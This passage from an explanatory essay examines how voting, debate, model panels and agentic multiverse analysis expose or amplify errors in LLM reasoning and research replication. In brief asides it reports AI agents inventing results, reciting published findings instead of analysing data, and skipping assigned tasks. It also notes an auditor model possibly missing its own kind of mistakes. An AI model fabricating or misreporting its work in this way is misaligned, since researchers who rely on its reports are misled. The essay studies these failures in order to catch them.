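Bertran and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit every run. The auditor read the full transcript, including code and intermediate results, whereas the reviewers in the immigration experiment read a summary of one analysis. It rejected 21 to 23% of the runs with the neutral or belief personas, and 53 to 57% of those that were told to seek support. These rejections narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. The auditor also had to catch plainer failures, since some agents in early tests had invented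 results or recited published findings from memory.

The auditor rejected only 18% of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it runs on, compared with 26 to 48% for the other three models. Sonnet may have done better work, but an auditor could also miss mistakes that it would make itself.

### How a vote can strengthen a cue

The usual way to combine separate chains of thought is self-consistency, which generates many chains and takes the most common final answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a vote over 40 chains raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school arithmetic problems. The method works when correct chains reach the same answer and mistaken chains reach many different ones. Even if a model is right only 30% of the time, the correct answer can win the vote as long as each wrong answer is less common.

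A cue makes the errors pile up on one answer. Take a question with two options and 11 independent runs, each with a chance p of giving the wrong one. The majority is wrong when at least six runs are:

P(majority wrong) = Σ from k = 6 to 11 of C(11, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs are wrong. The table shows the effect of a cue that adds 15 percentage points to p, for three starting values of p.

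| One run wrong, no cue | One run wrong, with cue | Majority wrong, no cue | Majority wrong, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 0.03% | 3% |
| 40% | 55% | 25% | 63% |
| 60% | 75% | 75% | 97% |

In the first row, the vote almost eliminates the effect of the cue, because most runs still get the right answer. In the second row, the cue makes the wrong answer more likely than the right one, and the vote increases the cue's effect from 15 points to about 39. More runs widen the gap further, as in the earlier example with 101 runs. The runs are independent of one another throughout and share only the prompt.

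With four options, a cue can change the result of a vote without persuading most of the runs. Suppose the right answer gets 40% of the runs and each wrong answer gets 20%, so a vote over many runs finds the right one. If a cue takes ten percentage points from the right answer and five from each of two wrong answers, and adds them to the wrong answer it favours, that answer wins the vote with 40%, against 30% for the right answer.

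Voting can go wrong even without any cue. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting hurt small models' results on most hard science problems. Repeated runs can also be too alike for a vote to help. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models stood in for individual voters, and Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. The errors were systematic, so five runs did no better than one for the worst-represented group.

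In *MONICA*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested voting against planted wrong answers. They used a vote over five runs as a baseline for their own method, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it reasons. On MMLU, with a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, voting raised accuracy from 38% to 42% when the cue was a user's suggestion and from 31% to 34% when it was an answer obtained through unauthorized access. Accuracy fell from 42% to 35% when the answer was in leaked metadata, and from 46% to 45% when it was in a validation function. These figures come from one weak model and have no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, a method that uses five times as much reasoning should improve accuracy more consistently.

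### Voting after a judge has screened the chains

*BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tests removing suspect chains before the vote, using a benchmark of questions about people from different social groups. Some questions leave out the facts needed to answer, so the right answer is "unknown", and a model shows bias when it picks the stereotyped person instead. The other questions include those facts.

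They first labelled the kinds of reasoning in about 250,000 chains to see which went with biased answers. Openly stereotyped remarks were not a significant predictor overall, though they mattered more on questions with missing information. The strongest predictor was overthinking, where the chain repeatedly expresses doubt and returns to the same options. This fits the finding by Macar and colleagues that a biased chain can consist of ordinary sentences, but it fits less easily with their finding that hints made chains *less* likely to reconsider.

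The test of voting used eight chains per question. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, read each chain with a list of the warning signs and marked it as biased or unbiased. The table compares the first chain alone, a vote over all eight, and a vote over only the chains marked unbiased. "Biased" means the answer was wrong and matched the stereotype.

| Model | Accuracy: one / eight / screened | Biased answers: one / eight / screened |
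|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.5% / 90.0% / 90.7% | 3.6% / 2.6% / 1.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.5% / 90.0% / 91.2% | 4.3% / 4.0% / 2.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.6% / 69.1% / 75.1% | 16.8% / 16.5% / 11.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.3% / 72.6% / 77.3% | 13.4% / 12.4% / 7.4% |

The plain vote fixed many errors but few of the biased ones. For Llama-3.2-3B, it raised accuracy by 3.5 points but reduced biased answers by only 0.4 points. Voting across eight runs filters out random errors, but not a stereotype that recurs from run to run. Screening reduced bias by about five more points in each Llama model.

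It is less clear why screening worked. The judge was far stronger than the models it screened and could probably have answered most of these questions itself, so it may have been rejecting wrong answers of any kind, not only biased ones. Ramineni and colleagues did not compare the screened vote with the judge's own answers. They also developed the warning signs on the same benchmark. On a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, the correlation between the judge's marks and biased answers ranged from 0.08 to 0.41, which beat earlier methods but is too weak to rely on as a filter.

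The method requires eight chains plus eight readings by a larger model. For Qwen3-4B, the seven extra chains raised accuracy by half a point, and the screening added just over one more. The Llama models gained about ten points in all. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes how gains from voting generally shrink as a model's single answers improve. The method therefore helps least on the models people most want to use.

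### Different models, same mistakes

Using several models seems an obvious way to avoid shared errors, and the Sonnet and Opus agents did choose different measures of market efficiency. But models from different companies learn from much the same text, and their mistakes overlap. If N answers each have the same error rate and the errors of any two have an average correlation of ρ, the answers carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

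N / [1 + (N − 1) · ρ]

This follows from the variance formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026). In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten models acting as judges, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 1/0.21, or about 4.8. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, even those from different providers. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only when the analysis ignored shared errors.

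Other measurements vary, but all show a large overlap. A survey, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), cites a panel of nine judges from seven model families that amounted to about two independent votes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper compares the 0.77 with 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but the human figures come from earlier research, and some of the correlation is unavoidable when an event surprises everyone.

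*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared errors can make a vote less accurate than the best single model. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so the vote discarded an available correct answer on about 14% of the questions.

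Using better models may not reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models that were individually accurate, and between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. For anyone assembling a mixed panel, the correlation between the models' errors on the intended task is a better guide than the number of companies represented.

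### Two instances arguing opposite sides

Debate assigns each run a branch instead of letting it choose one. Two instances argue for different answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides between them. Both answers get argued for whatever the cue, though the cue may still affect the arguments and the judge.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had one instance of Claude Opus 4.5 defend a true statement about a little-known scientific or technological development and another defend a false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges picked a statement before and after reading the debate. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, where the judge could question a single instance arguing for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

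The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, so debate evidently helped some judges abandon a mistake. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the debate group began ten points lower than the comparison group, which gave it more room to improve.

Results with AI judges were mixed. In the tests that gave the judges no prior belief, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, though that fall could be due to chance. When copies of the same model discussed a case as a panel, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did, but the reverse was true in panels of different models.

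*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a format in which one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem and a critic says whether it agrees. The critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

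In other systems, "debate" means that several instances exchange answers, revise them and then vote. Much of the benefit seems to come from having several answers. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of it to majority voting. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), the advantage of debate disappeared when three agents debating for three rounds were compared with nine separate samples from the same model. *MADIAVE* (2025) found a small advantage for debate when extracting product details with ten calls to GPT-4o. Debate reached 87.9% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for a vote and 85.7% for one call. None of these studies planted a cue that the models might follow without mentioning it, so whether debate exposes an unstated influence remains untested.

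### One run for each branch

When runs choose their own branches, the cue affects P(b | M, q, c), the share of runs that take each branch b. If a program assigns runs to the branches and reports each branch separately, that share no longer matters, and readers see P(a | b, M, q, c), how often each branch leads to the answer a. In the earlier invented example with branches A, B and C, when runs chose their own branches, a hint raised the hinted answer's share from 32% to 53%. A vote over 11 such runs would give that answer about 58% of the time, up from about 10% without the hint. With the hint, runs assigned to the branches would give it 80% of the time on A, 30% on B and 20% on C. Readers could then see that the answer depends on taking branch A, which a vote count could not show. These rates would still include the ten percentage points that the hint adds within each branch.

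Assigning branches can also save money. Only six of Gao and Xiao's 150 agents measured price impact with Kyle's lambda, a standard measure from finance. If each run has a 4% chance of choosing it, somebody would need 74 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it even once:

1 − 0.96⁷⁴ ≈ 95%

At the median cost of $3.17 for a first-round agent, that comes to about $235, compared with $3.17 for one agent told to use the branch. Someone has to know that the branch exists before assigning it, but free runs can turn up branches that nobody listed. After the pilot, Gao and Xiao built a framework that lists the branches directly, because so many agents had produced duplicates.

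### Who decides when the branches disagree

More runs can't settle a disagreement between defensible branches. The agents that found a rise in trading volume and those that found a fall could both be right, because the dollar value of trading can grow while the number of shares traded falls, if the price rises fast enough. The right measure depends on what the person asking wants to know. Someone studying how much money changes hands should use dollar value, and a vote among agents would only show which measure the agents prefer.

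Other disagreements have a right answer that somebody can check. A split among the models on the questions about Colombian law is a reason to have a lawyer read the statute. A statistician can rule on whether a method is valid, such as a way of calculating standard errors, preferably before seeing which ruling makes the result significant. Gao and Xiao leave these judgments to researchers, who weigh the agents' results as evidence.

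A hiring manager or a doctor has to act even when the branches disagree, and an AI judge is a poor tiebreaker if it has seen the same hint as the runs. The person responsible can at least see that the decision depends on, say, whether a senior applicant counts as overqualified, and make that choice openly. Agreement between branches is harder to interpret, because the answer may be sound or the runs may all have seen the same hint. Checking requires another set of runs without the hint.

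## Separate agents that list, vet, run and review every branch

After their pilot with 150 agents, Gao and Xiao stopped relying on independent runs to find the branches. Their second system, agentic multiverse analysis, takes a published paper with its data and code, lists the choices behind the main result, and recalculates that result under many combinations of the alternatives. It combines enumeration with commitment, because one agent decides which options are acceptable and how to test for significance before the system estimates the result under any alternative. It also separates duties so that no agent checks its own work.

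### From a list of choices to a reviewed grid

The system works as follows:

1. An agent records the published conclusion in a file, which a person reviews. Another agent must then reproduce the published estimates from the authors' data, or the run stops.
2. A listing agent writes down every option a researcher might plausibly consider, including ones it suspects are wrong. It has to name the variable or file each option would use, and it may not judge them. It found 138 to 266 options per paper.
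3. A vetting agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. An option must measure what the paper's claim is about, suit the research design, and not duplicate another option. The agent picks the four to eight choices it considers most consequential and combines their acceptable options into a grid of roughly 100 to 250 specifications. It fixes every other choice at one option and names the significance test in writing.
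4. An implementing agent writes and runs a script for the whole grid. If an option proves impossible, the agent must record the failure and may not substitute something similar.
5. A reviewing agent checks the script against the grid and recalculates three randomly chosen specifications. If it finds an error that makes the results untrustworthy, the implementing agent must fix it before anyone reports a result.
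6. Two more agents look up what the paper's authors wrote about the most threatening choices and assemble the report.

The vetting agent reviews alternatives before they are run, so it can't reject one because of its result. The auditor that Bertran and colleagues used, by contrast, judged finished runs. However, in the researchers' later and larger study, *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, the vetting agent reads a file containing the published estimate. If that estimate is barely significant, the agent could guess that a stricter test would overturn it. The later system also bars agents from reading critiques of the paper they are analysing, but most of the papers, and some of the critiques, were probably in the models' training data.

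### One paper from its choices to its verdict

Gao and Xiao call the ten papers A to J to protect their authors. Paper A estimates how a policy change on a single date affected people's later behaviour by comparing cases just before the date with cases just after it. The grid varied five choices: the sample, the definition of the outcome, the width of the window around the date, the shape of the fitted trend, and the extra weight given to cases close to the date. That produced 216 specifications.

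All 216 estimates showed a positive effect, as the paper had claimed. Some were duplicates, because different rules had selected the same window. Of the 191 distinct estimates, 58 (30%) were statistically significant. Significance depended mostly on how the outcome was defined, with 58% of estimates significant under the paper's definition and 2% under the alternative.

The vetting agent rejected the paper's control variables. Several described people after the policy change, so the policy could have affected those variables, and two jumped on the date of the change. Without the controls, the typical effect was about half the published one.

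The system also tested whether chance could explain the whole set of estimates, by pretending that the policy had changed on each of 172 other dates and recalculating the estimates. The result was significant (p = 0.035 for the median estimate), but only after the code review led to a change in the test. Originally, many of the false dates were so close to the real one that the real effect could affect the comparison, and p was 0.09. Moving those dates farther away was sensible, but it happened after the results existed and made a non-significant result significant. Naming a test in advance evidently leaves some choices about how to carry it out.

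The verdict was that Paper A's design holds up and its direction is unanimous, but its effect is about half as large as published.

### Ten papers and 1,755 estimates

A specification "survives" if it keeps the published sign and has a p-value below 0.05 under the named test. The last column of the table comes from a second run of the whole system on another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Papers D and F have two figures because each makes two claims that the system scored separately.

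| Paper | Specifications | Kept the published sign | Survived | Survived in second model's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | 30% |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | 6% |
| D | 192 | 99% / 40% | 78% / 7% | 0% (first claim) |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| F | 170 | 100% / 68% | 67% / 20% | not comparable |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | 6% |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | 38% |
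| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | 46% |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | 0% |

Of the 1,755 estimates pooled from the first run, about 79% kept the published sign and about 22% survived. Gao and Xiao write in their introduction that survival ranged from unanimous to zero, but the highest survival rate in their detailed results is 78%, and only agreement on the sign ever reached 100%.

The treatment in Paper C applied to whole areas, but the paper calculated its margin of error as if smaller units had received the treatment separately, which makes an estimate look more certain than it is. Calculating the margin of error by area left the direction of the result unchanged but raised the p-value of the paper's own specification from below 0.001 to 0.150, so the result was no longer statistically significant.

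The ten papers said little or nothing about many of the choices that mattered most. In five of them, the paper's own data contradicted an explicit claim about a choice. One stated that calculating the margin of error at the level of treatment did not change the results, but every headline estimate lost statistical significance when it was calculated that way. When authors identified and defended an important choice, the checks often supported them.

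The later study suggests that such silence is common. Its agents examined 1,855 choices that most threatened the conclusions of finance and accounting papers. The papers didn't mention 42% of these choices and gave a reason or check for just 7%. On a sample of 116 choices, the first model counted 42% as unmentioned and a second model counted 34%, so the exact rate is uncertain. Like a chain of thought that omits a hint, these papers left out something that could decide the answer. The authors didn't necessarily choose with the result in mind, since many of the choices probably seemed routine.

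The ten papers were not a random sample, so their survival rates may not be typical. The later study covered 324 papers and 62,409 specifications, and used a looser threshold of p < 0.10. On average, 25% of specifications supported the published claim. Twelve claims held in every specification, and nearly a quarter of the claims held in none. However, the agents had to rebuild most of the datasets and reproduced only 42% of the main estimates. Where they did reproduce the main estimate, an average of 41% of specifications supported the claim.

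### How quickly the paths multiply

A system that runs every acceptable branch doesn't have to pick one, but this is practical only if there are few enough branches, each produces a comparable result, and people agree on what makes a branch valid.

The number of paths grows exponentially. With k choices and m options for each:

number of paths = mᵏ

Seven choices with three options each give 3⁷ = 2,187 paths, which take about 36 minutes to run at one second per path. Ten such choices give 59,049 paths and take over 16 hours, and twenty give about 3.5 billion paths and take 110 years. The median paper in the later study had 26 choices with 215 options in all, which would give about 7 × 10²³ combinations if the options were spread evenly across the choices.

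So the system runs every combination of only a few choices. The vetting agent selects these and holds the rest constant, and that selection is itself an open choice. In the later study, the agent usually fixed the remaining choices at the paper's own option, and 40 of the 324 grids included a fixed option that the agent had rated invalid.

Changing one choice at a time would take far fewer runs. Seven choices with three options each would need only 15, one for the original and one for each of the 14 alternatives. Most published robustness tables work this way, but they can make a result look more robust than it is. Among claims the agents had reproduced, 64% of specifications with one changed choice supported the claim, compared with 57% of those with two changes and 47% of those with three or more.

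Data analysis suits this method because one script can loop through the whole grid. The ten assessments cost between $28 and $96 each, with a median of 3.2 hours of agent time. Ordinary reasoning would need a new chain of thought for every path, and there may be no fixed grid because an early decision often changes which later choices arise. Statisticians also have textbook rules for many of their choices, whereas there is no comparable rule for deciding when a job applicant is too senior.

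### Options that nobody lists

The vetting agent can rate only what the listing agent proposes, and the reviewing agent checks the code against the grid without checking whether the grid is complete. As with other lists of choices, an option left out at the start can therefore go unnoticed in every later check.

This happened with Paper I. The groups it compared were drifting apart before the treatment, by almost as much as the published effect. The first run adjusted for this trend in every specification, and 10% of them survived. GPT-5.6 Sol never listed the adjustment, and 46% of its specifications survived. In the cases Gao and Xiao observed, a missing option always made the paper look more robust, though leaving out an option that supports the conclusion would make it look less robust.

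Separating the duties doesn't help much if the agents tend to miss the same ideas. In the first run, the listing, vetting and reviewing agents were all instances of Claude Opus 5. None judged its own work, but an idea that model rarely produces could easily be missing at all three stages. Gao and Xiao recommend pooling proposals from several models, which should reduce omissions specific to one model, but not those they all share.

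Pooling can also add false alarms. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents test 579 findings from 20 papers based on a US cancer registry. They used six combinations of model and method, changing individual choices instead of running a full grid. At least one combination flagged a possible major change to 55 findings, and 41 of those were flagged by only one combination each. The models may detect different problems, or each may produce its own false alarms.

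A medical expert on the team examined ten flagged cases in detail, and nine did not show that a defensible alternative would change the result in an important way. In one of the nine, the original paper had found no significant improvement in deaths from bone sarcoma. An agent replaced the registry's category for bone and joint cancers with codes for the part of the body. This added 3,974 records and produced a significant improvement, but it also changed which diseases the analysis covered. The evidence is limited because one coauthor checked only ten cases, but it suggests that agents can accept alternatives that a specialist would reject, which makes sound results look fragile.

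### Disagreements about what is valid

GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original vetting on 66% of the 334 options that Gao and Xiao could match. Agreement was higher on how to estimate an effect (74%) than on what to measure and in whom (60%). The two runs reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. Apart from Paper I, the disagreements were about which significance test to use.

Paper H studied a randomly assigned treatment. The vetting agent chose a test that repeats the random assignment many times and counts how often chance alone gives an estimate as large as the real one, and none of the 180 specifications survived it. GPT-5.6 Sol chose a bootstrap, which randomly perturbs whole groups of observations, and 38% survived. When Gao and Xiao asked GPT-6 Astra to do only the vetting, it also chose the bootstrap. On Paper D, both OpenAI models concluded that no available test could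 give an informative p-value with so few treated and untreated units. Paper D's 78% survival rate, the highest in the study, therefore depends on the vetting agent's ruling, which both of these models rejected.

These disputes matter less for averages across many papers. In the later study, an agent restored options from the original papers that the vetting agent had excluded, and average support for the claims rose only from 23% to 26%. But the restored grids used the same significance tests, so this check did not cover the choice of test, where the models' rulings differed most.

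Agreement between reviewers wouldn't settle the matter either, because Miao and colleagues found that reviewers passed most of the analyses from agents with opposite beliefs. Fixing the ratings in advance prevents an agent from changing its standards to suit a result, but the standards may still be wrong.

### Errors that the reviews caught

Across the ten papers, the reviewing agents recorded five errors that made results untrustworthy and 41 that affected some results or their interpretation. Most were ordinary programming problems. At least two would have produced plausible numbers. In one, an agent had labelled an invalid shuffling procedure a randomization test. In the other, an agent had built a placebo test, which should find no effect, so that the real effect contaminated it.

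According to Gao and Xiao, the reviewing agents caught both errors before people reviewed the same files. This is good evidence that a separate reviewer is useful. It doesn't show that machine review is better than human review, because people reviewed the files second, and the paper doesn't list any errors they found.

In the later study, the first code reviews found critical errors in 49 of the 324 papers, and the agents fixed all of them. But 108 less severe findings were still unresolved at the end, 14 of which could change estimates. The researchers also had to discard work after noticing that the automatic check had passed two incomplete grids and that agents in two other runs had replied to a message instead of doing their task.

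Recalculating three specifications is also a weak check by itself. If 5% of a grid's estimates were wrong, three random draws would include at least one wrong estimate only 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³), so reading the code has to provide most of the protection.

### From a spread of results to one decision

Someone still has to decide what to conclude from the grid, and the survival rate can mislead them. In Paper J, 47% of specifications survived, but 90 of the 91 survivors also found an "effect" before the treatment took place. In Paper B, only 9% survived, but a separate method in the same paper gave much stronger support. A low rate can also mean the data are too sparse to detect a real effect reliably.

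The rate also depends on how many options of each kind the grid contains. One paper in the later study examined a law that states had adopted at different times. The vetting agent accepted three estimators designed for this situation. The paper's claim held in 100% of specifications with the first, 81% with the second and 2% with the third, for an average of 61%. Adding a fourth estimator with the same results as the first would raise the average to 71% without making the claim any more likely to be true.

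The useful finding is that the conclusion depends on the estimator. Someone who understands the law and the data has to judge which estimator fits. Gao and Xiao suggest that authors run the system before submitting a paper. If an alternative overturns their result, they can explain why that alternative is inappropriate or state that the conclusion depends on that choice.
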